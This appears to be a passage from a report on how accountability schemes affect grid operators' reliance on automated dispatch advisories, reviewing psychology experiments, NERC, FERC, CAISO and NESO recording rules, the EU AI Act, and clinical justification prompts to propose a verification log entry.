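A related problem could arise when software offers several remedies. Patil and colleagues report that process accountability can make people more susceptible to the decoy effect, in which a clearly inferior option makes a similar but better one look more attractive. An operator could easily explain why remedy A is better than remedy B without asking whether the line needs relief.

### A reviewer whose opinion is known

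People who know what their audience thinks can save effort by agreeing with it. If they don't know, they have to anticipate objections from several sides, which makes them examine their own reasoning. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested this with 325 participants and four political issues, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons.

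Some participants believed their answers were anonymous. The others expected to justify their opinions to another participant, whom the experimenters described as liberal or conservative, or did not describe. Half of the participants wrote down their thoughts before marking their position on a scale, and half wrote them afterwards. Trained coders rated the complexity of the thoughts from 1 to 7. A score of 1 meant that the writer saw only one side, and a score of 3 meant that the writer saw different sides but did not connect them.

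| | Anonymous | Audience with unknown views | Liberal audience | Conservative audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity of thoughts written before taking a position | 1.56 | 2.05 | 1.66 | 1.76 |
| Complexity of thoughts written after taking a position | 1.64 | 1.39 | 1.32 | 1.47 |
| Position, for those who wrote their thoughts first (higher is more liberal) | 4.80 | 4.68 | 5.49 | 4.37 |

Among participants who wrote down their thoughts first, only those with an unknown audience thought in significantly more complex ways than the anonymous group. Those who knew their audience's views moved their own position towards them. They weren't just pretending to agree, because the thoughts they wrote in private also shifted and accounted for much of the change. An operator who knows that a supervisor trusts the dispatch tool may therefore find sincere reasons to accept its advice.

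The experiment is limited evidence about verification. A score of 2.05 is still low, and complex thinking is not necessarily accurate. An operator could list arguments for and against a redispatch without looking at the flow meter. Political opinions also have no correct answer for participants to check.

Conformity also appears among professionals who answer to an audience they know. In *Do the Right Thing*, account, research and creative staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasize information that was acceptable to the people they felt accountable to rather than the most accurate information.

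Control room operators and supervisors may work together for years, so a reviewer can hardly keep his general opinions secret. He can still avoid revealing which answer he expects in a particular case. Reviewing acceptances as well as overrides would help, as would including decisions that turned out to be right, so that being chosen for review does not signal a mistake. Several reviewers with different opinions of the software could also take turns. These substitutes for an audience whose views are unknown are plausible but untested.

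### Reasons before the decision

Once people have made a decision, they can improve only their defence of it. *An accountability account* (Hall, Frink and Buckley, 2015) summarizes the finding from Lerner and Tetlock's review that people who learn only after a decision that they are accountable tend to rationalize what they did.

Early notice may not be enough to prevent this. In the experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, all accountable participants knew from the start that they would have to justify their opinions. Those with an unknown audience scored 2.05 for complexity if they wrote down their thoughts before taking a position, and 1.39 if they did so afterwards. Taking a position first made no significant difference for anonymous participants, so the combination of commitment and accountability produced the simpler, more one-sided thinking.

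A control room could therefore announce its accountability scheme well in advance and still get the wrong effect if operators accept an advisory and write their reasons at the end of the shift, because by then they are mostly defending a decision they have already made. Where time allows, operators should state a short reason before accepting. They can't do this when a line is about to trip, and the reviewer should allow for that when reading the later explanation.

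Commitment also affects whether people correct their mistakes. Tetlock and colleagues describe an experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board. An operator who accepts a redispatch at 14:00 and notices the flow on North at 14:20 may be similarly tempted to keep the redispatch, because reversing it means admitting the error. Reviewers should treat a prompt reversal as good conduct.

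### A reviewer operators respect

Respect for the reviewer is also on Tetlock's list of conditions. The evidence for it is less direct, but the mechanism is plausible. An operator who thinks the reviewer understands grid operation expects a weak explanation to fail. If he thinks the reviewer is ignorant, he may expect any technical-sounding explanation to pass, and if he thinks the reviewer is hostile, he will put his effort into protecting himself.

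Patil and colleagues argue that such signals matter more than the choice between process and outcome. Small changes in wording can turn a request for an explanation, such as "help us to understand why you see things as you do", into an accusatory demand that people defend their views. They also cite research in which close monitoring that signalled distrust made people less creative and less trustworthy. Hall and colleagues note that accountability was associated with worse outcomes for employees who had abusive supervisors.

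Operators who suddenly have to answer for outcomes may reasonably conclude that management doesn't trust them. In a field study that Patil and colleagues describe, people who distrusted a group of employees tended to prefer outcome accountability for that group.

Accountability need not feel like punishment, though. The accountable participants in the 1989 experiment were more nervous than the anonymous ones (4.30 against 3.11 on a seven-point scale), but they also had more fun (3.93 against 3.15). None of this research isolates the effect of a reviewer's competence, so the evidence for using respected reviewers is weaker than the evidence for the recommendation about timing.

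### Could accountability increase automation bias?

An operator who expects questions may decide that the safest answer is "I followed the software". If so, accountability would produce defensive reliance, in which people follow the software because that is easier to defend than overriding it. The argument needs four premises:

1. The operator expects to answer for the decision.
2. He expects more blame for a mistaken override than for following a wrong advisory.
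3. He wants to avoid blame and lets this influence his decision.
4. Checking the advisory first would not make accepting it much easier to defend.

A small calculation shows how much the second premise matters. Let *p* be the operator's estimate of the chance that the advisory is wrong. Let *A* be the blame for accepting a wrong advisory, *R* the blame for rejecting a right one, and *c* the burden of justifying an override. Accepting costs him *pA* on average, and overriding costs (1 − *p*)*R* + *c*. If he cares only about protecting himself, he overrides when

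*p* > (*R* + *c*) / (*A* + *R*).

If wrongly accepting an advisory and wrongly overriding one bring equal blame, and overriding requires no paperwork, an operator overrides any advisory they think is more likely wrong than right. If a wrong override brings three times as much blame as a wrong acceptance, they override only when they think the advisory is more than 75% likely to be wrong. If overriding also requires paperwork that they mind a fifth as much as the blame for a wrong acceptance, that threshold rises to 80%, so they would accept an advisory they thought had a 70% chance of being wrong.

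Clear evidence meets even this threshold. An operator who sees 150 megawatts on a supposedly open line knows that the advisory is based on an error. Unequal blame therefore does the most harm when the evidence is ambiguous or when the operator avoids looking for it. He may avoid looking because he would lose his excuse if a record showed that he opened the North display and still accepted the advisory.

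The fourth premise is the easiest for a control room to change. If the reviewer asks what the operator checked whether he accepted or overrode the recommendation, accepting without checking is no longer safe for the operator. Requiring a justification only for overrides makes accepting the easier choice.

Three experiments provide indirect evidence that people use software to shield themselves from blame. In *The Buck Stops There*, Stout, Dennis and Wells (2014) asked 94 graduate business students whether they would let a software agent arrange their travel to a job interview. The researchers expected accountable students to delegate less, but the intention to delegate rose with perceived accountability. They suggest that the students may have seen delegation as a way to shift blame. However, the study measured only intentions, and delegating did not require the students to ignore evidence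 that the software was wrong.

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, gave 200 people an AI adviser for a price classification task and showed some of them explanations of its advice. The explanations directly reduced how often people abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice. But they also increased trust in the AI and shifted perceived responsibility towards it, and both changes were associated with more of these errors. The experiment did not vary accountability, so it supports only the idea that people who see software as more responsible for a decision follow more of its mistakes.

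*Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* (Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, 2023) comes closest to testing the whole argument. Participants estimated the value of a house, received an estimate from an algorithm or an estate agent, and then gave a final figure. Some were deciding whether to sell the house, while others were reporting its value on a loan application, where they could expect an outside party to examine the figure. The outcome was the weight of advice, which is roughly how far a person moves towards the adviser's figure as a share of the initial gap. Someone who starts at $300,000, receives advice of $340,000 and ends at $330,000 has a weight of 0.75.

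When participants knew nothing about the adviser's accuracy, they gave the algorithm more weight in the loan application than in the decision to sell. In a further experiment, people who wanted to be objective preferred the algorithm over the human more strongly than people who wanted to be accurate did. Both results fit defensive reliance. But selling a house differs from applying for a loan in more than accountability, and giving advice more weight is not an error if the advice is good.

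None of the three experiments tested whether reviewers blame overrides more than acceptances. A control room can test this on its own reviewers by giving them two versions of a case with the same evidence and harm. In one version the operator follows a wrong advisory, and in the other the operator overrides a correct one. If reviewers judge the override more harshly, operators have good reason to accept advisories to avoid blame.

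Accountability can also make operators reject too much of the software's advice. If reviewers have recently seen the software fail, they may blame an operator three times as much for a wrong acceptance as for a mistaken override. Without paperwork, the threshold for rejecting advice then falls to a 25% chance that it is wrong, so an operator who wants to avoid blame rejects advice that he thinks is 70% likely to be right.

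Research on algorithms gives this some support. Aghazadeh and colleagues describe a study in which people forecast the success of MBA applicants. After seeing errors, people abandoned an algorithm sooner than they abandoned a human, even though they had seen the algorithm make smaller errors on average. In another study, auditors who learned of past errors discounted evidence from an AI system more than evidence from a human specialist. In much of this research, people did not have to justify their choices, so accountability might strengthen or weaken this tendency.

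The house experiment suggests that accountability can strengthen it. A high but imperfect accuracy rate increased reliance on the human adviser for both the loan application and the decision to sell. For the algorithm, the increase was smaller for the loan application than for the decision to sell. Accountable people may pay more attention to the errors that such a rate implies. Their reliance was weaker than one would expect, but this doesn't amount to excessive rejection.

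Patil and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people held accountable for accuracy were less likely to use a statistical rule the experimenters gave them. They present this as evidence that outcome accountability can encourage ingenuity. An operator whose tool is right 199 times in 200 would usually be wrong to abandon it and look for something better.

Accountability can therefore increase or decrease reliance, depending on which mistake people expect to have to explain. The experiments in which accountability reduced automation bias show that defensive reliance is not inevitable. Le and Kunz's participants had to answer for checking the AI's output, which undermines the fourth premise.

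### Supervisor, auditor and market monitor

Grid operators may have to answer to several audiences at once. The research above was not about these audiences, so what follows is an inference from it.

The shift supervisor is the most promising reviewer of verification because he knows the work and can ask about a decision while the operator still remembers it. But operators know their supervisor's opinions and depend on his goodwill, so they may conform. A respected operator from another crew could do some of the reviews, with the supervisor involved only in serious cases.

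A compliance auditor examines whether the company has followed mandatory rules and kept the required records. Operators know what the auditor wants, and they may complete every entry whether or not they checked anything. If the auditor also judged the quality of their reasoning, the company would probably turn that reasoning into a checklist. It seems better to show the auditor that reviews take place and to keep discussions of individual judgement separate, as far as the rules permit.

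A market monitor watches a wholesale electricity market for manipulation and faulty prices. It asks about money, such as why a cheap plant ran less and an expensive one ran more. An operator who followed the dispatch software can answer easily, while one who overrode it may have to give a long explanation. Defensive reliance on the software is therefore most likely when operators answer to the monitor. The company could answer the monitor's questions itself, using the operator's record, instead of sending the operator to defend each override.

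The three audiences may also want different things from the same decision. In the breaker example, the supervisor might approve because the operator was cautious, the auditor because the record was complete, and the monitor because the operator followed the dispatch. All three could be satisfied even if nobody had looked at the flow on North, so at least one reviewer has to ask directly about verification.

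### Recommended settings

| Choice | Recommended setting | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Process or outcome | Judge how operators verified the advisory and let them choose suitable checks. Tell them when engineers establish whether it was right. | Mixed. Many laboratory experiments favour process, but a ten-month tournament favours outcome. The case rests largely on how rarely operators see usable outcomes. |
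| Known or unknown view | Don't reveal the expected answer, and review acceptances as well as overrides. | Moderate for more complex thinking, from an experiment on political opinions. Untested for verification. |
| Before or after the decision | Announce the scheme in advance and ask for a short reason before acceptance when time allows. | Moderate. Accountable people thought in more one-sided ways once they had taken a position. |
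| Choice of reviewer | Use an experienced operator whom colleagues respect and who asks questions without accusing. | Weak. The theory is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. |
| Which decisions need reasons | Ask the same question about accepted and overridden high-consequence advisories. | Weak. It follows from the defensive-reliance argument, which has only indirect experimental support. |

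## What grid operators already have to record and explain

Existing rules treat accepted and overridden advisories very differently, so asking operators the same question about both would be new. Control rooms already keep many records of actions, such as an instruction to a power plant to raise its output, and of messages, meaning the words that two people exchanged. A justification requirement would also have operators record their reasons, which existing rules require much less often.

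### What the reliability standards capture

NERC's reliability standards are mandatory in the United States and much of Canada. Each standard contains requirements, which a company must meet, and measures, which list evidence that would show it has met them, often including operator logs. *COM-001-3 Communications*, for example, requires reliability coordinators to be able to communicate with the transmission operators and balancing authorities in their area. A coordinator can show this with physical equipment or with dated evidence such as test records, operator logs, voice recordings or electronic messages. The log is only one acceptable form of evidence, and the standard doesn't prescribe what an operator should write in it.

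TOP-001, the main standard for real-time transmission operations, also uses logs and recordings as evidence that operators gave instructions and that others followed them. It requires a real-time assessment of the grid at least once every 30 minutes. A time-stamped computer record can prove that the assessment ran, but it doesn't show whether anyone compared the result with a meter reading.

Under the same standard, a company that can't comply with a transmission operator's instruction, for instance because complying would damage equipment, has to tell the transmission operator. The standard doesn't require companies to explain why they complied with an instruction.

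A separate NERC standard, *COM-002-4*, covers spoken instructions. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates US wholesale electricity markets, approved it in an order titled *Communications Reliability Standards*. The standard relies on three-part communication, in which one person gives an instruction, another repeats it (not necessarily word for word), and the first confirms that the repetition was right. Balancing authorities, reliability coordinators and transmission operators must assess at least once every 12 calendar months whether their staff follow the communication rules.

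In the breaker example, suppose the operator phones the expensive plant, asks for 80 more megawatts, hears the instruction repeated and confirms it. The call would pass the assessment even though the redispatch is based on a false breaker status. The assessment is a form of process accountability, but it covers how operators communicate, not whether they check the information behind an instruction. It could still be a useful starting point, since companies already have to examine how their operators work even when nothing has gone wrong.

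EOP-004 requires companies to report certain serious events, such as the loss of a large amount of customer demand, within 24 hours of recognizing them or by the end of the next business day, whichever is later. The report covers what happened, and the written description on the standard form is optional. NERC studies causes separately, in its event analysis programme.

The list of reportable events in EOP-004 includes a control centre's complete loss of monitoring or control for 30 minutes or more. Wrong advice from a tool that keeps running is not on the list, unless the advice leads to one of the listed events. Nobody would have to report the breaker example, because the software stayed in service and no customers lost power.

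### Exceptional dispatch in California

The rules that do require reasons come from electricity market regulations. CAISO's market software normally determines which plants run and how much they produce. When the software can't keep the grid reliable, operators instruct a plant directly, which CAISO calls an exceptional dispatch. According to CAISO's *Exceptional Dispatch Report* (2024), the operator logs each instruction and the reason for it. FERC orders from 2009 and 2010 require CAISO to report on exceptional dispatches every month.

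CAISO counted 185 exceptional dispatches in January 2024, up from 128 the month before. For each entry, it lists the reason, area, date, start and end times, megawatts, and whether the instruction raised or lowered the plant's output relative to its day-ahead schedule. An entry can combine several instructions with the same reason, area and date, so operators may have made more than 185 decisions.

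Voltage support and planned transmission outages account for most of the list. Three rarer reasons are more informative about how operators use software.

Six entries give "software limitation" as the reason. CAISO's software can't schedule a plant's starts and stops over several days. If a plant has to stay off for 24 hours once it stops, the software may shut it down at midnight even though the grid needs it the next day, so the operator keeps it running. Operators also use this reason when the system that sends dispatch instructions fails. In both situations, the operator knows something the software can't take into account.

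The reason recorded for one entry, for 290 megawatts in the San Diego area on the afternoon of 10 January, is "incomplete or inaccurate transmission". The name suggests that the software's information about the network was wrong or incomplete. An operator who noticed the flow on the North line and refused the redispatch might log this reason.

Twelve entries give "reliability assessment" as the reason, which CAISO uses for problems found by real-time contingency analysis, other study tools or operating procedures. In these cases an operator may be overriding one program because of another program's output. Suppose that in the breaker example the dispatch software had recommended nothing, and the operator had ordered the redispatch after seeing the overload in the contingency analysis, without checking that analysis. He could truthfully have logged "reliability assessment", and his entry would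 have looked like a considered override of the market software.

A scheme that counts overrides therefore has to specify which tool the operator overrode. It also has to record more than a category, because CAISO's categories describe the problem the operator was trying to solve but not the information he used to confirm that the problem was real.

### Operator-initiated commitments under Order 844

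In 2018 FERC imposed a similar duty on all grid operators that run wholesale markets under its authority. The rule, *Uplift Cost Allocation and Transparency in Markets Operated by Regional Transmission Organizations* (Order 844), concerns commitments, which are decisions to bring a plant into service or keep it there. A commitment counts as operator-initiated if it is made after the day-ahead market for any purpose other than minimizing the total production costs of serving demand.

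For each of these commitments, the company must publish the size, the zone, the start time and the reason. The categories of reason must include system-wide capacity, constraint management (keeping flows within the grid's limits) and voltage support, and the company may add others. It doesn't have to name the plant or the specific constraint.

FERC had first proposed publication within four hours. CAISO objected that it prepared its reports by hand from operators' logs, and FERC settled on a deadline of 30 days after the end of the month. The requirement took effect later in individual markets. FERC (2019) allowed PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, to start its report on 1 October 2019.

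The rule is meant to make the market more transparent. A plant that runs for reliability may earn less from the market than it costs to run, and the grid operator then pays it the difference, called uplift. Market prices don't include these payments, so if operators start the same plant every evening to support the voltage near a city, the local price may not reflect that need. Publishing the reason lets investors see the need and perhaps build equipment that meets it more cheaply. FERC also wanted market participants to be able to question how grid operators make these commitments.

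Some supporters hoped that publication would also change behaviour. In joint comments on the proposal, Diversified Trading and eXion Energy argued that publication would give grid operators an incentive to reduce the need for such commitments. That is a reasonable aim for a market, but the R Street Institute, a think tank, pointed out that these commitments often occur when the system is under stress, which is also when an operator most needs to feel free to depart from the software.

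Order 844 doesn't simply divide decisions into overrides and acceptances. PJM told FERC that it had no automated commitments, because its programs only suggest them and operators do further analysis before committing a plant. It asked whether it should report all of these decisions. FERC answered that when a program makes a recommendation and an operator takes the final decision, the company must report the commitment if the underlying process did not minimize total production costs. Applied to an operator's possible decisions, the definition gives these results:

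| Operator's decision after the day-ahead market | Must the company publish a reason? |
|---|---|
| Accepts a start recommended by a process that minimizes total production costs | No |
| Accepts a start recommended by a process that does not minimize them | Yes |
| Starts a plant on his own judgement for reliability | Yes |
| Rejects a recommended start and leaves the plant off | No, because there is no commitment to report |

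The last row follows from the definition, although FERC doesn't discuss that case. Accepting advice can therefore require a report, and rejecting it may not. In practice, acceptance usually goes unreported because market software generally minimizes costs within the reliability limits it contains. PJM's operators may well analyze such a recommendation carefully before accepting it, but Order 844 gives PJM no reason to publish that analysis.

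Grid operators can also change the software's advice by changing its settings. One setting, the transmission constraint penalty factor, caps the cost of keeping a line within its limit. With a penalty factor of $1,000, the software will use a redispatch that costs $999 to relieve the line, but if relief would cost more than $1,000, it relaxes the limit in its calculation.

Order 844 requires companies to state these factors in their tariffs, along with any process for changing them. Potomac Economics, a firm that monitors several US markets, told FERC that it had seen grid operators raise and lower the factors in real time. XO Energy, another commenter, said the Midcontinent grid operator MISO published its reasons for such changes and PJM did not. Both comments predate the rule, so current practice may differ.

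Staff can change the software's settings instead of overriding its advice. If someone lowers a penalty factor until the software stops recommending an expensive redispatch, the operator can accept the new advice and the log will show no override. An accountability scheme meant to measure how often staff disagree with the software would have to record changed settings as well as overrides.

### Skipped units in Britain

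Britain's system operator balances supply and demand in the last hour or so through the Balancing Mechanism, a market where power plants and batteries offer to raise or lower their output at a price. Taking the cheapest suitable offers first is called following the merit order. A unit is "skipped" when the control room passes over it and uses a more expensive one.

National Grid ESO's *Dispatch Transparency* dataset lists the actions taken in this market and the reasons for them. It grew out of a commitment in the company's 2020–21 plan. When market participants asked about skipped units, National Grid ESO answered that it uses the dataset to "allocate reasons" to actions outside the merit order. The share of actions to which it could not allocate a reason was consistently below 1% each month.

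This wording suggests that the company classifies actions afterwards and that control engineers don't state their own reasons at the time. If engineers had to give a reason for every skip, it's hard to see why some actions would have none. If the reasons are added afterwards, the dataset explains departures, but the engineers who decided on them didn't have to justify them. It also can't show what an engineer was thinking. A line limit might be a good reason for skipping a unit that the engineer had simply overlooked.

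The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which took over these duties in 2024, also publishes how often skips occur. Its *Skip rates* page describes two measures, which NESO says it tracks "to ensure we are accountable for our performance". One compares avoidable skips with all the balancing actions the control room could have taken. The other is narrower and omits that context.

The consultancy LCP Delta proposed the method behind the figures. For data published from 16 December 2024, NESO added exclusions for units that sit behind a network constraint and could not have been instructed. Answering questions from the industry, NESO said the method also excludes units that must run for at least 31 minutes once they start. It put the cost of skips made while balancing energy at £2.9 million a month, or about £35 million a year.

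NESO answers to the market for its skip rate, which is a form of outcome accountability. A lower rate looks better regardless of how the engineers achieved it. This pressure may reach the control room, where following the merit order is the obvious way to avoid adding to the rate. NESO publishes no comparable rate for how often its engineers followed wrong advice.

However, an engineer may skip a cheaper unit by following the software rather than overriding it. In the same answers, NESO explained that the control room groups units into zones, partly to manage workload and partly to suit its current dispatch algorithm. If the algorithm looks for the cheapest unit within one zone, it may recommend a unit that costs more than one in another zone, and an engineer who accepted the recommendation would skip the cheaper unit. This is an inference from how the zones work, and NESO doesn't say how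 often it happens.

NESO also has a research project to improve the control room's dispatch advice. The project also aims to help engineers work more closely with their tools and to help the company explain its dispatch reasoning to the market more clearly. Its early results include two promising machine-learning models. If better advice leads engineers to follow the software more often, the skip rate may fall, but a lower rate would not show whether they check the advice.

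### Does an operator have to explain accepting an advisory?

None of these rules requires operators to explain why they accepted an advisory that follows the cheapest dispatch within the grid's limits. Order 844 is the clearest exception to the general pattern because it covers recommendations that don't minimize costs, but the company has to report what the commitment was for, not whether the operator verified the recommendation.

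As a result, operators usually have to do paperwork when they depart from the automated dispatch, but not when they accept it. Suppose the breaker example took place in California and two operators received the redispatch advisory. One makes a commission error by accepting it within seconds, and does not have to explain the decision. The other checks the flow on North, realizes the advisory is wrong and instructs the cheap plant to keep running. She has to log an exceptional dispatch and a reason, and her decision appears in a report to the federal regulator.

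The asymmetry has a good reason, but one unrelated to automation bias. Prices already reflect most of what happens when operators follow the market software, so traders and investors don't need a separate account. Departures from the software create costs that prices don't show, so a regulator who wants the market to understand those costs will naturally ask about the departures. FERC's stated reasons for Order 844 concern prices, investment and the cost of reliable supply, not whether operators check the advice they accept.

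The rules therefore leave open whether acceptances need an explanation. A company can ask its operators to explain them for its own purposes without changing the market reports. It would need to keep those explanations in a separate record, since a public category such as "constraint management" is too broad to show how an operator reached a decision.

Each departure also requires fairly little paperwork. In California the operator logs the instruction and a reason, and other staff can prepare the report. The burden *c* of justifying an override, from the previous section's inequality for defensive reliance, is therefore above zero, but perhaps only slightly. Even a small difference in effort can influence which option people choose, though, so it matters for the design of the log entry. Publication may add to the burden because outsiders can count a company's departures and compare months.

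### Guidance and law on AI tools

In November 2024 NERC published a white paper on artificial intelligence and machine learning in real-time system operations, which discusses the operator's final say over such tools. It doesn't fill this gap, because a white paper is advice and doesn't create a duty the way a reliability standard does. And although having the final say lets an operator reject an advisory, it doesn't ensure that anyone will ask why he accepted one.

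The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organization supported by utilities, has started an initiative called SAFERai.power to assess AI tools before companies put them into critical service. T&D World reports that the initiative has more than 25 founding members, including NERC, PJM and MISO. They plan to produce a framework that covers risk scenarios, failure modes and levels of autonomy. They also plan to produce templates for vendors and utilities to document a system's risks, and an open-source assessment toolkit.

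These documents would describe the tool, not the decisions operators later make with it. They could still help operators catch wrong advice, as the lesson about errors did for the students in Skitka's crew experiment. However, the effect of a list of failure modes is untested.

The European Union's AI Act goes further because it is binding and mentions automation bias by name. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended as safety components in the management and operation of electricity supply. This probably doesn't cover every automated advisory. A safety component protects people or physical infrastructure, so a program that only looks for the cheapest dispatch may not qualify, and some conventional optimization software may not count as an AI system.

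For the systems it does cover, the Act requires the following:

- The system must be able to record events automatically in a log, and the company that uses it must keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
- The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or override its output.
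- The company that uses it must assign the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this group of systems.

An automatic log could show when the software issued an advisory and, depending on its design, when the operator accepted it. The Act doesn't require a written reason for either an acceptance or an override. For most uses of systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the Act requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, and the log must identify them. It has no such rule for electricity supply, so a European grid operator could comply fully and still have no record of whether anybody verified an advisory.

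## Designing the log entry and the required justification

No existing rule makes grid operators record how they verified an advisory, so a company that wants such a record has to design its own. The entry should make the operator look at independent evidence before acting, and it should give a reviewer something to compare with the stored data. Most practical experience with required justifications comes from hospitals, where doctors have long had to enter reasons for their decisions in prescribing software.

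### What a required reason did to antibiotic prescribing

Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for influenza, colds and acute bronchitis, although the drugs rarely help. In 2016 Meeker and colleagues reported an 18-month trial of ways to reduce such prescribing, with 248 clinicians in 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles. All the practices received education about prescribing guidelines. The researchers randomly assigned each practice to none, some or all of three further measures.

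In one measure, accountable justification, the software prompted clinicians who ordered an antibiotic for one of these illnesses to write a reason, which it put in the patient's record, where colleagues could read it. Another, peer comparison, was a regular email telling clinicians whether they were among the best performers. The third suggested other treatments.

*Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, a small pilot of the same measures, describes the justification prompt in more detail. The prompt summarized the guideline and offered a free-text box for the reason. If the clinician left the box empty, the record would read "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". Clinicians who cancelled the order did not have to give a reason. The software did not show the prompt for patients with conditions such as heart failure, because the guidelines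 did not apply to them.

*Effects of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care* (Linder, Meeker and colleagues, 2017) followed the practices for another year after the measures stopped. The follow-up figures below come from Healio's *Long-term interventions needed to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (2017).

| Visits with an inappropriate antibiotic | Start of trial | Month 18 | Start of follow-up | A year later |
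|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline education only | 24.1% | 13.1% | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 4.8% | 6.3% |

During the trial, accountable justification reduced inappropriate prescribing by 7.0 percentage points more than education alone (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1), a large effect for a text box. But the practices with education alone also improved by 11 points, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have greatly overstated the text box's effect. The same problem appeared in the very small pilot, with a fall of 8.0 points among three clinicians who had to justify themselves and 8.6 points among four who did not.

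Most of the benefit disappeared after the prompts ended. In the following year, the justification practices lost 6.5 points relative to the education-only practices. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports that only the peer comparison group was still doing significantly better than the control group. The USC Schaeffer Center gives the researchers' two explanations, that peer comparison did not depend on prompts in the medical record and that physicians may have come to see careful prescribing as part of their professional identity. Writing reasons for 18 months did not create a lasting habit in these practices, so a control room should expect to keep its justification requirement permanently.

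The trial is weaker evidence about automation bias than its effect size suggests. Clinicians had to give a reason only when they went against the guideline, which made them follow it more often. This was an improvement because the guideline was nearly always right. An operator who accepts a wrong redispatch has the opposite problem, and requiring reasons only for overrides would make it worse. The trial does support the narrower claim that people do less of whatever they have to explain to colleagues, for as long as they have to explain it.

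### The same effort for accepting and overriding

Even a little extra typing can discourage people from correcting software. In a 2026 experiment, *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 participants checked values that an AI had extracted from tables in companies' greenhouse gas reports, and accepted each one or flagged it as wrong. Participants who also had to type in the correct value when they flagged an error made fewer corrections overall and accepted more of the AI's wrong values than those who only had to flag it.

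Participants had the correct value in a table in front of them, so the extra work was small. A bonus payment for high accuracy had no meaningful effect, and it didn't matter whether the AI's first three suggestions were all right or all wrong. Participants' attitude to AI before the task was the strongest predictor of performance, and sceptics detected errors more reliably. So even a well-designed form will work better for some operators than for others.

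In a control room, an override often involves more work than an acceptance anyway, since the operator may have to find another remedy and phone a power plant. A justification on top of that widens the gap. The inequality for defensive reliance can show what an equal requirement does. Suppose overriding costs the operator a writing burden *c*ₒ and accepting costs *c*ₐ, with *A* and *R* again standing for the blame for a wrong acceptance and a wrong override. An operator who cares only about protecting himself now overrides when

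*p* > (*R* + *c*ₒ − *c*ₐ) / (*A* + *R*).

If operators must write equally burdensome justifications for accepting and overriding a recommendation, the writing doesn't affect their choice. The choice shifts if only overrides need a justification. If wrongly accepting and wrongly overriding bring equal blame, and an operator minds the writing a fifth as much as that blame, the operator will override only when the recommendation seems more than 60% likely to be wrong, up from 50%.

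The same short form should appear whether the operator accepts or rejects an advisory. An operator who rejects one should be able to save the entry without working out a better dispatch. If a market rule requires more details about the override, other staff can add them later.

Operators also need to account for neither accepting nor rejecting an advisory. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied an alert that recommended treatment for patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure. Doctors had to accept the recommendation, choose a reason for overriding it, or click "remind me next visit", which needed no reason. They chose the reminder for 182 of 1,243 alerts, and in 18 of these cases they chose it again at a later visit. Samal and colleagues think that some doctors were short of time but that others may have used the reminder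 to avoid giving a reason. A dispatch advisory that expires unanswered has the same effect as a rejected one, so the log should treat it as a decision.

### Codes, free text or a named piece of evidence

Hospital software usually offers a list of standard reasons for overriding a warning. These are quick to choose and easy to count, but they have turned out to be poor evidence of what doctors did. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) examined 496 overridden warnings about dangerous drug combinations. The sample came from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, so the results may be worse than average. The most common reason was "will monitor as recommended". Of the 121 medically appropriate overrides that gave this reason, only 43 had patient charts showing that the prescriber had done the monitoring.

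This reason is a promise, and nobody can check a promise when the operator or doctor makes it. Promises are common in such lists:

| | Overrides | Share explained by something the doctor would do later |
|---|---|---|
| Slight and colleagues | 496 | 61% |
| Samal and colleagues | 742 | 89% |
| *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* | 6,551 | 60% |

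Each share is the sum of the relevant categories, such as monitoring the patient, adjusting the dose or repeating a measurement. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, also lists "will monitor" among the most common reasons. In the kidney study, this was partly because the alert appeared as soon as the doctor opened the patient's chart, often before the doctor had the information to decide. One doctor wrote, "Never met him yet. This field is too early".

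Free-text reasons can be even less informative. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock et al., 2022) analyzed 4.2 million overrides in two Saudi hospitals. Doctors selected no reason for 38% of them, and for another 43% the reason was "physician approved override", which only repeats that an override took place. Doctors typed something into the text box in fewer than one case in 200, and 68% of these 13,461 entries were meaningless characters, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

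The hospitals' software produced more than three alerts for every inpatient drug order, most of them about duplicate drugs, so it is not surprising that doctors entered meaningless text. Yet two pharmacists judged 79% of a sample of 307 overrides to be appropriate. The doctors often had a good reason that they did not write down. Slight and colleagues examined 80 cases in which prescribers chose "other" and left the text box empty, and found a possible reason in the patient's notes in 70 of them. An uninformative entry is therefore weak evidence of a bad decision. Its main fault is that a reviewer can't use it to tell good decisions from bad ones.

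A better form would ask the operator to name a piece of independent evidence and say what it showed. An entry such as "Flow meter on North, 150 MW" takes a few seconds to type, and a reviewer can compare it with the stored measurement. The operator could pick the source from a short list (line flow meter, call to the substation, neighbouring control room, other) and enter the reading or answer in a box. The list also needs a "none available" option, because operators without independent evidence would otherwise have to invent some.

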